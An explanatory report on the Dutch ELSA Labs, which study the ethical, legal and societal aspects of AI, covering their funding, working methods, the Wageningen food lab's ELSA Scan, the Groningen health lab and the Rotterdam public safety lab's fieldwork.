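# The Working Methods of the Dutch ELSA Labs for AI

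## What the ELSA Labs are and the method they are meant to share

The Dutch ELSA Labs are research consortia that study the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of artificial intelligence while people are still building and testing the systems. Each lab works in one field, such as food, health care, defence or the news media. In the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2024), the labs' researchers describe some labs as physical sites and others as virtual communities. The labs are supposed to share a method in which researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens work together on an AI application in the place where people will use it. Their ethical and legal analysis is meant to change the application's design.

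### Who set them up and who pays

The Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership now known as AIC4NL, began working on the ELSA Lab concept at the end of 2019. It explained that it did so because developing AI jointly with the public may sound logical but rarely happens. In July 2021 it presented a position paper, *ELSA Labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*. It aimed for 25 labs by 2027 and later raised the target to 30.

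The labs received their first large sum in January 2022, when NWO, the Dutch research council, awarded more than 10.9 million euros to five projects (*More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs*, 2022). Five ministries, including the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Justice and Security, had initiated the call for proposals. The projects run for five to six years. A sixth government-funded lab, on poverty and debt, opened in Heerlen in December 2022.

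| Lab | Field | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Sustainable Food Systems | Farming and food | Wageningen University & Research |
| Northern Netherlands | Health care | University Medical Center Groningen |
| AI-MAPS | Public safety | Erasmus University Rotterdam |
| Poverty and Debt | Public services | Brightlands Smart Services Campus |
| Defence | Military AI | TNO, an applied research institute |
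| AI, Media & Democracy | Journalism and media | University of Amsterdam |

A second round, with a different focus, drew on the National Growth Fund, a state fund for long-term economic growth. Before the call opened, Holland High Tech announced a budget of about eight million euros and a requirement that at least half of the new labs take up questions from companies developing AI for the market. NWO funded four projects. Radboud University described two of them in *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare*, a lab on decision support for doctors (1.7 million euros) and one on fairness in medical AI (2.3 million). The University of Groningen (2025) announced another in *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers*. EWUU (2026), an alliance of Dutch universities and a hospital, reported that NWO's ELSA Lab programme also gave 2.3 million to a lab on patients'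 and clinicians' values in medical AI.

The number of labs depends on what counts as one. In December 2022, the coalition put it at 22, six of them with government funding, in *The importance of a human-centric approach to AI*. Its 2024 magazine lists 25. The coalition's website also lists 25, with one lab replaced by another, although only 17 then held the coalition's label, a formal mark that a lab fits its aims. Two of the medical labs were on both lists before NWO funded them, so a lab can have the name well before it has funding. The Radboud and Groningen labs appear on neither list, at least under their present names. The total in late 2026 may therefore be slightly above 25, if none of the others has closed.

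### ELSA before AI, and the charge against it

Anne Fleur van Veenstra, Liesbet van Zoonen and Natali Helberger, who edited the coalition's position paper, trace the term ELSA to the human genome project of the 1990s, whose researchers felt a need to study the social side of their own work. Programmes in nanotechnology, neuroscience and robotics later adopted the practice. In 2009, Zwart and Nelis found some common features in these efforts: they crossed disciplines, looked ahead to future developments, involved interested parties, and kept their researchers close to the technology.

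The same two scholars worried that this closeness could make ELSA work the "handmaiden" of new technologies, helping to introduce them when it ought to question them. Hedgecoe had been blunter in 2003, calling ELSA "a rhetorical device used to gain support among policymakers and funders". Forsberg, looking back on Norwegian programmes in bio-, neuro- and nanotechnology, reported that researchers there felt funders too often added ELSA projects to an innovation programme whose aims were already fixed, and used them to win legitimacy.

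European funders moved from the ELSA label to responsible research and innovation (RRI), under which innovators are expected to anticipate effects, include affected parties, reflect and respond. Its supporters argued that RRI treats innovation as a repeated process with many actors and much social tension, while ELSA assumes a straight line from design to development to use. Others saw no fundamental difference and thought researchers were mostly adapting to the language of the funding calls.

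The position paper concedes much of this. It admits that ELSA's favourite story, in which engineers drove technology alone until ELSA let society in, is partly a stereotype that serves to justify ELSA. It also agrees with the RRI camp on the main point, that innovation does not run in a straight line, and its editors say so to their own funder, the Growth Fund. The fund had recommended "Societal Readiness Levels" and "Pathways to Impact", two planning models that the paper calls somewhat behind the state of the art because they assume linear progress. The paper's remedy is the lab itself, in which the affected parties join at the start, work where the technology is in use, and stay for repeated rounds.

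This answers the complaint about add-ons fairly well but the complaint about legitimacy less well, because a lab can start early and still depend on a programme whose purpose is to speed up the use of AI. The editors prefer the word "aspects" to "implications" or "issues" partly because the more neutral term suits the context of the Growth Fund, which is a small instance of what Hedgecoe described. The public safety lab has gone further than the position paper on legitimacy. On an Erasmus University Rotterdam page, its researchers acknowledge that working closely with developers can bias them in favour of AI, and they commit to treating "No AI" as a serious possible outcome in every case study.

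The labs have more or less dropped the quarrel with RRI. Vincent Blok, who leads the food lab at Wageningen, writes in the coalition's 2024 magazine that RRI is an especially fruitful source for ELSA research because it supplies concepts for anticipating effects and tested tools for assessing them. A later journal article, *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* (2025), explicitly builds the lab approach on RRI, collaboration among the four groups, and social labs, which are series of workshops and small pilots around a social problem.

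### Four borrowed concepts

The method combines four ideas, all of them older than the labs.

A living lab is a real-life setting where users and other parties develop and test an innovation in repeated rounds. The position paper mostly refers to working "in situ" and gives an urban data lab in Amsterdam and a policy lab at TNO as examples.

Co-creation is joint work in which the parties help to define the problem and shape the solution. It requires more of them than consultation, in which someone else has already drafted the plan. The editors found that co-creation in AI had seldom gone beyond usability studies and A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of a product and keeps the one that does better.

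The quadruple helix is collaboration among academia, industry, government and civil society, including citizens. It extends the triple helix, an earlier model with only the first three. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Quintuple Helix*, Carayannis and Campbell added civil society and the public at large.

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the values at stake in a technology, and whose values they are, and then building them into it. Related methods include privacy by design and non-discrimination by design. The labs are particularly interested in contestability by design, which means building a system so that the people it affects can challenge its decisions and how it works.

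The position paper's case for involving all four groups in the quadruple helix starts from the failure of principles to change designs. By 2021 there were plenty of ethical frameworks for AI. Van Veenstra, Timan and colleagues had compared fifteen of them and found no consensus on what the listed values meant, little clarity about what to do when values conflict, and no systematic account of who should be responsible for what. For example, a framework may require a team to protect privacy and avoid discrimination. To check for discrimination, the team may need data on ethnicity, which the privacy requirement rules out collecting, and the framework doesn't explain how to resolve the conflict. The position paper argues that this is unlikely to be solved by ethics lessons for data scientists or by sessions in which philosophers and lawyers talk to developers. Value-sensitive design at least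 gives a team a procedure, but it also requires the team to ask whose values count, and to answer that, all four groups need a real part in the work.

The editors also draw on research on the social shaping of technology, which holds that people and organisations go on changing a technology, and being changed by it, long after its introduction. An assessment that ends at launch will miss those effects, so they propose a living lab. They argue for contestability because they doubt that all participants will be reasonable and well disposed. They point to protests against 5G masts, wind turbines, vaccines and AI itself, and conclude that a design process has to make room for opposition.

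### The seven requirements

The position paper turns all this into seven one-line requirements for a lab, which need some explanation of what they involve in practice.

1. A lab addresses a societally relevant issue, for instance one from the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals. So it should start from a problem, such as debt, and not from an algorithm in search of a use. The goals are broad enough that this excludes very little.

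2. It collects validated and documented insights together with several kinds of stakeholder. A lab therefore has to keep records that others can check and reuse, and a finding that only its own researchers have looked at does not suffice.

3. It develops solutions through design thinking, with improvement cycles in real-life settings. Design thinking is a family of methods in which a team studies users, builds a rough version, tries it out and revises it. The demanding part is the setting. A tool for debt counsellors, say, would go to counsellors with real clients, and the team might learn that they ignore its warnings on busy days, or that clients stop opening letters. It would then change the tool or the rules around it and try again. Partners have to let outsiders in for this, and to expose people to something unfinished. Timing is awkward too. The Poverty and Debt lab reports in the 2024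 magazine that addressing questions too early can hinder innovation. Yet a question that comes late meets a finished design, and ELSA is an add-on again.

4. It generates its insights and solutions with data-heavy and algorithmic techniques. A lab needs people who can build or at least take apart an AI system; a reading group of ethicists would not qualify. Read strictly, the requirement also tilts a lab towards solutions that use AI, and so sits uneasily with the public safety lab's "No AI" option.

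5. All four groups of the helix take equal responsibility for developing and coordinating the lab's activities. Taken at its word, this goes a long way beyond inviting citizens to a workshop. Patients or residents would help to decide which projects the lab takes on and which it drops, with the same standing as the university or the company. The position paper contains no voting rule or share of the budget that would bring this about, and the grants pull the other way, since the leaders of the first five projects all came from universities, an academic hospital or TNO. The partner lists published by the Netherlands AI Coalition are uneven as well. The health lab in Groningen started with two regional patients' organisations. AI-MAPS had the national police, Google, Deloitte and a Rotterdam housing association. The defence lab had universities, the ministry and two security organisations,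 but no citizens' group. Of course a partner list only shows who signed up, which is not the same as who decides.

6. It has a communication policy for sharing results with stakeholders and society at large. The labs have put some effort into this one. They have published three magazines, and for the latest, Plantinga, Aarts and colleagues (2025), in *ELSA Labs Magazine 3*, had every lab give space to at least one of its partners. In the autumn of 2026 they organised a free three-day festival in Rotterdam, which Erasmus University Rotterdam's *AI Hype, Hope and Humanity* advertised to families as well as academics.

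7. It takes responsibility for scaling up its solutions so that they affect society. A pilot with a good report at the end is not enough; someone has to get a second hospital or municipality to adopt the result. The labs themselves find this hard. One panel in the festival's programme had the title "Realising Impact with ELSA Research: Why Is It So Darn Difficult?"

The position paper's editors raise two problems with giving citizens an equal role. The first is self-selection, because the citizens who take part are those with the interest, time and means, and people who do not use a technology are often overlooked. The second is expertise, because a meaningful debate about AI takes some basic knowledge, which many citizens probably lack. The editors cite the citizen panels of the Danish Board of Technology as an impressive example of public participation, but add that such initiatives typically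 suffer from both problems. They conclude only that citizens' involvement may need "specific attention", which is a weak response given how much the method depends on that involvement. The obvious remedies also conflict to some extent, since the more a lab trains its citizens, the less representative of the public they become.

### What the labs found when they compared methods

On 13 June 2024 the labs held a methodology conference in Wageningen. Its workshops drew 28 researchers from six labs and covered how to identify ELSA issues systematically, how to engage stakeholders, and how to turn solutions into law and policy. The results appear in the coalition's 2024 magazine and are the labs' own account of themselves, though a fairly frank one.

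The participants' map lists nineteen methods in use. Some are standard social science, such as interviews, focus groups, surveys and ethnographic observation. Lawyers contributed case studies of court rulings and analysis of legislation. They also contributed the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator lets developers test a product under adapted rules. Other methods include co-design sessions, living labs, artistic research and "cultural probes", which are creative assignments through which people record their habits and values. Two labs that satisfy the seven requirements may therefore have little procedure in common, for example if one relies on court rulings and the other on artists.

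Their difficulties were more alike. Stakeholders with conflicting interests did not trust one another. Researchers often lacked the technical detail they needed because it was not clear how the AI system would work. Power was also unequal, which the participants thought could lead to ethics washing (the use of ethical talk as decoration) and hinder real engagement with vulnerable groups. They advised researchers to build long-term relationships, press for as much technical detail as possible, aim at structural change as well as improving the current case, and remain "distanced and critical". It is not obvious how researchers can stay critical of a partner whose trust they have spent years earning, which is a practical form of the handmaiden problem.

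The participants also criticized their own work. Labs tended to look at single applications and ask about privacy or transparency, while many of the larger worries concerned the market power of the big technology companies, surveillance as a business model, and workers' loss of skills. The participants therefore proposed adding two criteria to the existing framework. Systemic anticipation means looking beyond the individual AI system to wider ethical, societal and environmental effects. Interdisciplinary collaboration means cooperation between technical and social scientists. The two groups disagreed even about the "A" in ELSA, with the technical scientists focusing on immediate issues and details and the social scientists on broader implications and cultural meanings.

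Three older principles still applied across the labs: tackling major societal challenges, involving a wide range of stakeholders, and working experimentally in repeated rounds. The second is weaker than in the 2021 list, since involving stakeholders is much less than giving them equal responsibility. Beyond these principles, the participants concluded that no single procedure fits all labs, and that a uniform one might not be desirable because the uses of AI differ so much.

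Since January 2023 the labs have had a joint network project, led by Mirjam Plantinga, who heads the health lab in Groningen, and Maurice Groten of the Brightlands AI Hub. Its main product is to be a "blueprint" for an ELSA Lab. Plantinga told the Netherlands AI Coalition that the labs first needed a common language and way of working, and that the blueprint would cover which forms of collaboration succeed, what methods the labs use, whether they achieve the impact they want, and how they can become lasting centres of expertise. Wageningen University & Research's *Generating impact with ELSA labs* describes the blueprint as a set of guiding principles, which is about as much as the 2024 findings would support.

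The blueprint still appears to be in preparation. Wageningen's page lists the project as active and describes the blueprint in the future tense, and the programme of the 2026 festival has no session on it. The programme has a session on the "First Insights" from an ELSA Declaration, to which visitors could contribute their experiences during the event. The project has funding for six years, to the end of 2028.

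## From ethical and legal questions to a usable tool: the food and health labs

While the labs' common blueprint is still in preparation, the food lab at Wageningen has finished its own tool, the ELSA Scan. It consists of a questionnaire followed by an interview, in which an expert helps the developers of an AI system for farming or food find the ethical, legal and social issues it raises. Van Hilten, Ryan and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it in *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects (ELSA) for AI*, in enough detail to show what they gained and lost. The health lab in Groningen set out to build an online tool for medicine, which does not appear to have come out yet. The lab has given patients a more lasting role than the food lab's workshops gave farmers.

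### Twenty-three aspects from eleven articles

The Wageningen researchers wanted a tool for a single sector because general rules leave out much of what matters on a farm. The EU's AI Act applies to all sectors alike, and the more than 200 general guidelines on AI ethics rarely mention animal welfare or the environment.

They first searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for work on the ethical, legal or social side of AI in farming and food. They kept to European countries because the legal questions depend on European law. The search returned 79 articles, and they rejected 68 of them: 37 were not about farming or food, 22 were not about AI, six did not deal with ELSA and three had case studies from outside Europe. That left a narrow base of eleven articles, two of them by Mark Ryan, who also co-wrote the scan. The search also required the phrase "artificial intelligence" in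 the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed an article on milking robots that did not use the term there.

To sort their findings, the researchers started from eleven themes that Jobin and colleagues had drawn from AI ethics guidelines around the world. They replaced trust, which they saw as a value underlying all the others, with bias and discrimination. They also dropped dignity and solidarity, because the farming articles did not raise them. The articles raised several matters that the general list lacked, such as animal welfare, industrialisation and power asymmetries. For example, a supplier has power over farmers if it lets them use its AI only when they already buy its seeds or tractors, which makes it hard for them to leave. The final list had 23 aspects, of which eight were ethical, seven legal and eight social.

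### How an aspect becomes a question

An EU expert group had already drawn up a general checklist for developers, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Developers answer its 47 closed questions on their own. Van Hilten and colleagues compared their 23 aspects with the expert group's guidelines and found that nine lacked adequate questions. They then wrote a question for each of the 23.

Non-maleficence, for example, is the duty to avoid harm. On a livestock farm, the animals are the most obvious ones at risk, so the question for the dairy case became what positive and negative effects the system might have on animal life. The wording matters because a developer asked "does your system harm animals?" will probably just say no, while an open question about effects requires a longer answer. Workshop participants answered that cows might live shorter lives, that total antibiotic use might rise,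 and that farmers who spend less time with their cows might miss a sick one because the data show nothing wrong.

Other translations were less successful. In the general list, non-maleficence and human rights have identical questions about how the technology challenges values, norms and established rights. The question for bias and discrimination is which ethical standards should guide the AI, and it does not mention bias.

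### The weeding robot and the sick cows

The researchers tried out the questions in two workshops of two and a half hours each. They chose nine questions, three of each kind, and adapted them to the cases.

The first case was a farm robot already on the market. It has 14 depth-sensing cameras, drives along fixed GPS paths and can mow the weeds between crops so that the farmer doesn't have to spray them. Eight people were in the room: two employees of the company, one official from the Ministry of Agriculture, three researchers, a moderator and a note taker. The organisers found it hard to recruit people from civil society, so nobody represented it and no farmer took part.

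The clearest result was legal. The company had no employee responsible for law or policy and did not know about the AI Act, so a legal expert explained it during the session. The ministry's official concluded that similar exchanges would be important for other AI companies, especially small ones. On harm, the company said it could program the robot to respond to a dog, a bird's nest or a fence if national policy required it, but that only works for dangers someone has thought of in advance. The company was better prepared on data, because farmers share theirs with an independent cooperative and decide together what happens to it. The discussion still raised a new concern that the robot could also gather information of interest to the ministry or the police.

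The second case, still at the design stage, was a university's software to advise on the treatment of mastitis, an inflammation of the udder and the most frequent and costly disease on dairy farms. The workshop had two dairy farmers, two ministry officials, four academics (two of them software engineers) and four employees of a dairy technology company. The moderator and note taker bring the total to 14, although van Hilten and colleagues elsewhere give it as 16. They count the farmers as civil society because farmers would use the system. This is a broad use of the term, since the farmers are also the likely customers. Although the discussion was largely about cows, no animal welfare organisation took part, and neither did any consumer group.

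One question was how the developers knew that AI was the best solution to the problem. After a silence and some prompting, it led to the most useful exchange of the two workshops. Participants said that a vet who sees a cow with mastitis almost always proposes some treatment, usually antibiotics, yet about 60 percent of cows with symptoms recover without any. They thought this share might reach 80 or 90 percent with better diagnosis. The software could therefore be valuable for advising when *not* to use antibiotics, and the developer noted this as an improvement. The article does not report whether the design later changed. Participants also pointed out that choosing the right treatment depends on knowing which bacterium is responsible, which the software's existing data would not reveal.

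The researchers also asked about trade-offs between profit and animal welfare, but respondents talked instead about liability, since the vet is legally responsible for deciding on antibiotics. This was useful because the developers of the treatment-advice system had not known who made the final decision. The group concluded that the software should suggest options and leave the decision to the vet and the farmer.

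### A tool for the developer alone

Ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, all from Wageningen, then reviewed the questions. The ethicists thought some were too general to answer in a 90-minute interview, and warned that the scan might miss structural problems such as surveillance. The lawyers wanted to know how far developers were following new regulation and whether it affected their work. The social scientists objected to leading questions and said that some aspects needed discussion among all four groups of the quadruple helix.

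The final scan has 25 questions. A developer first answers 15 in an online survey, on topics such as the type of AI, who owns the data and who is legally responsible. An ELSA expert reads the answers and then asks ten open questions in an interview. The expert first asks which ethical, legal and social aspects come to mind, to avoid steering the answer. The developer receives an overview of the issues, references to relevant laws and the expert's recommendations, but no score.

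The researchers kept only questions that a developer could answer without other stakeholders. Following a few aspects from the first list to the last shows the effect most clearly.

| Aspect | First question | Question in the final scan |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | How will you prevent advice that raises profits at the animals' expense? | How does the technology prioritise the welfare of animals, plants and the environment alongside human interests and profits? |
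| Industrialisation | How could the system disrupt the whole sector? | Almost the same |
| Avoiding harm | How does the system challenge values, norms and established rights? | None |
| Power asymmetries | What prevents some people from suffering the effects while others benefit? | None |
| Costs and other economic aspects | How do ELSA compete with economic values? | None |

The social scientists had criticised the first animal welfare question as leading, but the new one is leading in the other direction, because it assumes that the technology prioritises welfare. Van Hilten and colleagues expect that developers alone cannot fully address eight of the 23 aspects: bias and discrimination, avoiding harm, responsibility, human rights, effects on gender, class and race, effects on society's view of food production, power asymmetries, and costs. The bigger loss is that none of these eight has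 its own question in the scan. The scan therefore includes a question about how stakeholders benefit from the technology, but no matching question about how it might hurt them.

The final scan also omits the question that led to the antibiotics result, which was whether the problem could be solved in another way. The public safety lab, by contrast, treats "No AI" as a possible outcome in every case. The dairy participants had also said that they would not have found some of the issues by answering the questions on their own, without discussion. A good interviewer may make up for some of this, but does not have the expertise of a vet or a farmer.

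There is still a reasonable case for the compromise. The robot company did not know about the AI Act and could have learned about it from a cheap scan. Bringing four groups together for every farm robot would be slow and expensive, and a small firm can do little about the market power of the large agricultural companies. The researchers present the scan as a first step before a lab setting with all four groups, and they are open about what it leaves out. The risk is that a busy company will stop after the scan and say that it has done its ELSA work.

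Van Hilten and colleagues report that the scan is already in use in a Dutch project on hands-free farming technology and at agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities. In its catalogue, agrifoodTEF offers something more ambitious than the scan, an *ELSA lab* in which parties work together "on an equal footing". These uses of the scan had not yet been evaluated when the article came out, so it is not known how often the scan leads anyone to change a design.

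### Looking beyond the single system

The Wageningen group addresses these limits through the wider lab process. In *ELSA Labs for responsible AI*, Hao Wang, Vincent Blok and Mireille van Hilten divide existing approaches into two types. The first type turns ethical and legal concerns into design changes but risks overlooking power and structural problems, while the second creates good dialogue but struggles to change the design. The scan is mostly of the first type. The lab process is meant to achieve both good dialogue and design changes by adding negotiation among the four groups, and reflection on participants' assumptions, to practical design work.

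The group also distinguishes three levels at which AI has effects. A handbook chapter, *Elsa labs as method to study AI-based systems* (2026), describes them as follows:

- The micro level is the technology itself and includes ethics by design, for instance making an algorithm's advice understandable.
- The meso level is the industry or sector, including the power relations within it.
- The macro level covers questions about professional identity, the meaning of work and even the meaning of life.

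The mastitis software raises issues at all three levels. Whether a farmer can understand its advice is a micro question. Who controls the data from the cows is a meso question because the answer affects the balance between farms and technology companies. This was the farmers' main concern about regulation in the workshop. At the macro level, farmers who rely on the software may lose some of their expertise on cows, which raises the question of whether they still have the job they wanted.

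The chapter argues that value-sensitive design and responsible research and innovation, which the labs both borrowed from, have limits as frameworks for responsible AI. The three levels help a lab see what interviewing a developer will miss, which addresses a complaint from the 2024 conference that labs focused too much on single applications. They are less useful for deciding who should act. A developer can fix an unclear explanation, but changing the balance of power between farmers and their suppliers requires a competition authority, a ministry or a strong cooperative, and a workshop has no authority over any of them.

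Money matters at every level, and Ryan and Blok (2025), who co-wrote the scan, now argue in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?* that ELSA research has neglected it. Their search for literature on ELSA returned 675 results, most of them irrelevant because they involved people called Elsa or the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. Of the 16 suitable papers, ten did not mention economics, three touched on it, and three said that it should be part of ELSA without explaining how.

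This is weak evidence about the Dutch labs, because many of the ten papers were about publicly funded genomics or teaching, where, as Ryan and Blok acknowledge, economics may not have been directly relevant. The scan itself is better evidence, because its makers identified costs and other economic aspects as one of the 23, wrote a question about them and then dropped it.

Ryan and Blok want to build economics into the four features that Zwart and Nelis described. They think that making it a fourth pillar, beside the ethical, legal and social ones, would distort the purpose of ELSA. A lab would add an economist to its team, anticipate effects on costs and jobs, and bring in companies as stakeholders. One objection is that economics already gets more than enough attention in the AI industry. They reply that this is why ELSA researchers need to understand it, since companies will ignore recommendations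 that don't consider how they make money.

Ryan and Blok's main example is Zillow, a US property company that used AI pricing models to buy and resell homes. The models misjudged the market, Zillow overpaid, and it lost 10 billion dollars in market value and cut a quarter of its staff. Ryan and Blok suggest that early ELSA work might have revealed the risk. They may be right, but Zillow had every financial reason to want accurate prices, so ethics and profit were easy to align. They also mention a harder case, a social media platform that keeps an algorithm because it increases engagement and profit, despite the social tensions it creates. An economist could help a lab explain why the platform won't change, but the lab would then need regulation or public pressure more than a better argument for the company.

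### The health lab in Groningen

The health lab at the University Medical Center Groningen (UMCG) started from a similar complaint. It told the Netherlands AI Coalition that what was missing were practical tools for applying ethical principles to the development of AI. According to UMCG's *ELSA AI lab Northern Netherlands (ELSA-NN)*, its online tool should guide people through the whole process from developing an AI system to using it in health care. The knowledge for it comes from four use cases, each with a different kind of data:

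- **Genetic data.** Dutch newborn screening tests about 170,000 babies a year for 27 rare diseases. If it moved to genetic sequencing, AI might be necessary to interpret the variants quickly enough to report results within days.
- **Monitoring data.** Smartwatches and activity trackers record exercise, sleep and heart rate, and AI turns the results into personal advice on lifestyle.
- **Personal health data.** Generative AI summarises patient records and drafts answers to patients' questions, which should reduce doctors' paperwork.
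- **Synthetic data.** AI generates artificial patient records to enlarge datasets that are too small or skewed, without linking the new records to real patients.

Newborn testing and smartwatches have much less in common than a weeding robot and a mastitis adviser do. A parent waiting for a baby's test result faces very different risks from a person ignoring a smartwatch, so a tool that covers both may have to stay general, which the Wageningen researchers wanted to avoid.

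Lawyers at the lab also planned a data protection impact assessment for each use case. Ethicists study the moral views of the people who develop and use the systems, and other researchers study people with low incomes and little education, for whom AI may worsen existing health inequalities. Psychologists planned a survey in which each participant would respond to one of the use cases, followed by an experiment to test whether information that addresses people's concerns reduces those concerns and increases acceptance. But some concerns about medical AI are justified, and a lab that measures success by acceptance comes close to the "handmaiden" role that Zwart and Nelis feared.

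The lab's patient and public advisory board is a partial safeguard. Its nine members, chosen for their different backgrounds, meet about four times a year and advise on all the lab's planned activities. Zorgbelang Groningen, a patients' organisation, coordinates the board. The board has a clear advantage over two workshops at Wageningen, because people who meet regularly can follow a project, learn the subject and ask what happened to their earlier advice. However, its members only advise, while the position paper's seven requirements call for equal responsibility. A board that advises a research lab also may have no say over an AI system that a hospital buys.

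Patients also contributed to the lab's most developed framework so far. *PREFER-IT* (Pita Ferreira, Soriano Longarón and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day workshop on making health AI inclusive, held in Leiden in February 2025 with 37 people, including three patient experts. Before the workshop, participants and a separate patient group voted on which problems mattered most. The researchers had used ChatGPT to help draft the statements for the vote, and one participant added a statement objecting to the use of AI for choosing topics.

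On the second day, each of three working groups worked with a patient expert to create a fictional patient and map that person's path through the health system. They kept these maps at hand while developing solutions. One group discussed patients who had too little say, which led it to propose a European training programme for patient representatives. The workshop produced more than 180 ideas, which were grouped into eight themes, including representative data, fairness and real-world testing. Project teams using the framework are meant to go through these themes at each stage of an AI system's life, decide what to do and name someone responsible.

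Undocumented migrants, for example, may avoid care because of their residence status, but a hospital's standard data format may have no code for this, so the information is lost. A team using the framework would record the gap, explain why it is going ahead anyway and specify a local adaptation.

Pita Ferreira and colleagues warn of tokenism, since patients cannot reshape a study if researchers consult them only after fixing the questions. Patients helped to set the priorities before the team's own workshop, but the three patient experts arrived only after the groups had spent a day defining the problems. The framework has not had a proper trial, and its creators list testing in real projects as a next step.

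There is no public sign that the online tool, which is separate from PREFER-IT, has been released, tested or used. UMCG's page on the lab still describes testing as a future step. The *Annual report 2025* of the Data Science Center in Health, the UMCG centre that houses the lab, mentions public lectures with the lab on medical AI and inclusivity but no tool. The lab has produced smaller aids in the meantime. Its ethicists presented a model for developing trust in medical AI at a symposium in October 2024, and participants found it helpful, according to UMCG's *Responsible AI innovation is a joint effort*. The larger tool is still needed. Proposals from the Leiden workshop included a toolbox to help developers apply ethical and legal guidelines and a support tool for compliance, which is close to what the Groningen lab had planned to build.

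## Working with citizens: the public safety and poverty labs

The patients who advise the Groningen lab meet with it regularly and know their role. The public safety lab in Rotterdam and the poverty and debt lab in Heerlen want to work with people who are more reluctant to take part, because they distrust the authorities or because debt carries a stigma. Both labs want these people to help decide what to research. In a frank published account of its attempt, the Rotterdam lab reports that residents had a fair amount of influence on the research but almost none on their neighbourhood.

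### Starting from a lamp post

The Rotterdam lab is called AI-MAPS, short for AI Multi-Agency Public Safety Issues. According to TU Delft's *AI-MAPS*, its 20 partners study nuisance in neighbourhoods, high-impact crime, and crowds and events. Four PhD candidates cover ethics, law, society and technology. An advisory board of committed partners has decision-making power, while a sounding board of other interested parties does not.

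Public safety is too large a subject to study whole, so the lab starts from one object, such as a smart lamp post or an algorithm. *Studying Surveillance AI-cologies in Public Safety* (Jacobs, van Houdt and coons, 2024) sets out the steps. The researchers first visit the device as any passer-by might, and note whether a sign mentions AI and whether they feel safe. They then draw a map with the device in the middle and everything related to it around it: the manufacturer, the police, the cables, even the sun. They do not yet rank these or describe the relations, to avoid judging too soon who matters. The map mainly helps them raise questions, such as whether "visitors" is a good enough label for both people with limited mobility and teenagers the police would like to move on.

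The researchers then ask about power: who made the device, who chose it, who defines safety, who is protected from what, and who has not been consulted. Other lists cover ethics, law and society, with questions about misuse, legal responsibility and the effects of income or housing.

The sun is on the map because AI-MAPS adds a fifth group, the environment, to the usual four. Erasmus University Rotterdam describes this "quintuple helix" as a way to include non-human actors and "multi-species justice". It raises practical questions, such as how much energy a camera uses or whether street lighting disturbs animals, but parts of it are harder to apply. On one site visit, the researchers brought a dog as a research partner to represent nature. Its joy at being on the beach made them more aware of animals, but people still had to decide what that meant for the cameras.

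The lab calls its relationship with the police, municipalities and companies a "critical friendship". The researchers stay in touch with partners for a long time and keep questioning their assumptions rather than aiming for quick agreement. This approach is their answer to the old charge that ELSA researchers become handmaidens of technology.

### A test on the beach

Jacobs and colleagues tried out the method at the Living Lab Scheveningen, three kilometres of seaside in The Hague where the municipality tests smart-city technology. They visited three times, spoke with nine security experts and followed the project for nine months.

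Residents and local businesses had helped the municipality develop its first ideas. They complained mostly about traffic jams, illegal parking, rubbish and loud parties. The municipality then labelled these as public safety problems, a description that suited the use of cameras. One insider explained that safety was a "stronger argument" because it made it easier to find a department or police unit willing to support an experiment.

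In one experiment, software was meant to recognise fights on camera and alert a municipal employee, who could call the police. The project's decision-makers ended the experiment because the software was not good at identifying fights. The security authorities also concluded that counting people and detecting groups did not help them spot risks. Jacobs and colleagues mention no public objection that contributed to these decisions.

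Residents had more influence on another pilot. Some were worried about young people who hung around on the boulevard using nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which became illegal as a recreational drug in 2023. The municipality and two start-ups tested whether a camera could detect its use. The test met its technical goals, and the municipality removed the camera while it discussed what to do next. The worried residents had clearly shaped a decision, but officials already listened to them, so their influence is not evidence that other citizens had any. The camera was aimed at other citizens, and some people considered the experiment disproportionate and biased. The project's experts admitted that public involvement stayed shallow, and that people who face racism may not say so at a public round table or may not come at all.

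The critical friendship left room for disagreement. The researchers showed a draft of their article to the project's experts, who saw the start-ups' use of beach footage to train their systems as collaboration. The published version still describes it as private appropriation of public data. Jacobs and colleagues report that their questions affected their partners, who went on discussing them without the researchers, but they do not link any specific decision to the questions.

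### ELSTA and the climate protests

A drawback of starting from a device is that the technology stays at the centre. An early one-page checklist by Marc Steen, a TNO researcher who helps the lab's disciplines work together, also began by describing the technology (Steen, in *ELSA-in-a-box*). The lab later moved to ELSTA, in which the T stands for technological aspects. Steen (2024) explains in *ELSTA and Transdisciplinary Collaboration* that the extra letter was intended more to reduce technology's weight than to increase it. An ordinary impact assessment examines what a technology does to society. ELSTA puts an event or practice at the centre and examines it from four sides, only one of which is technology, because society also shapes technology.

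The event is a "boundary object", something concrete that people from different disciplines can work on together even though they see it differently. Steen's example is an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud. A data scientist may use "fraud" to mean anything the algorithm flags as unusual. An administrative lawyer would look at how the person applied, and might find a complicated procedure and an honest mistake. The two could discuss fraud in general for a long time without noticing this difference, but would probably notice it quickly if they looked at one claimant's file together.

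In 2023 the shared case was a series of climate protests in The Hague, where protesters, the city and the police all used technology. Majsa Storbeck, the lab's PhD candidate for social aspects, describes the fieldwork in the Netherlands AI Coalition's 2024 magazine. The researchers observed blockades by the activist group Extinction Rebellion. They also shadowed and worked alongside police liaison officers in the field and open-source intelligence officers at headquarters. They then interviewed activists and police officers, and used what each group told them in their conversations with the other. By the end of 2023 they had done about 45 interviews.

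Working with the police gave the researchers a view of the force that activists could not have provided, though it may also have made activists warier of them. Storbeck calls the methods "quite traditional". The researchers also kept the traditional power to choose the questions, which activists and officers then answered. For the next case, Storbeck wanted "co-researchers" instead of participants.

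### Lombardijen

The lab therefore turned to participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help set the questions, produce the knowledge and act on it. From March 2024 to June 2025, its four PhD candidates worked in Lombardijen, a small neighbourhood in Rotterdam South. Crime there was stable, but residents' sense of safety had fallen sharply since 2018 and by 2024 was among the lowest in the city. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) is the lab's own account of the project.

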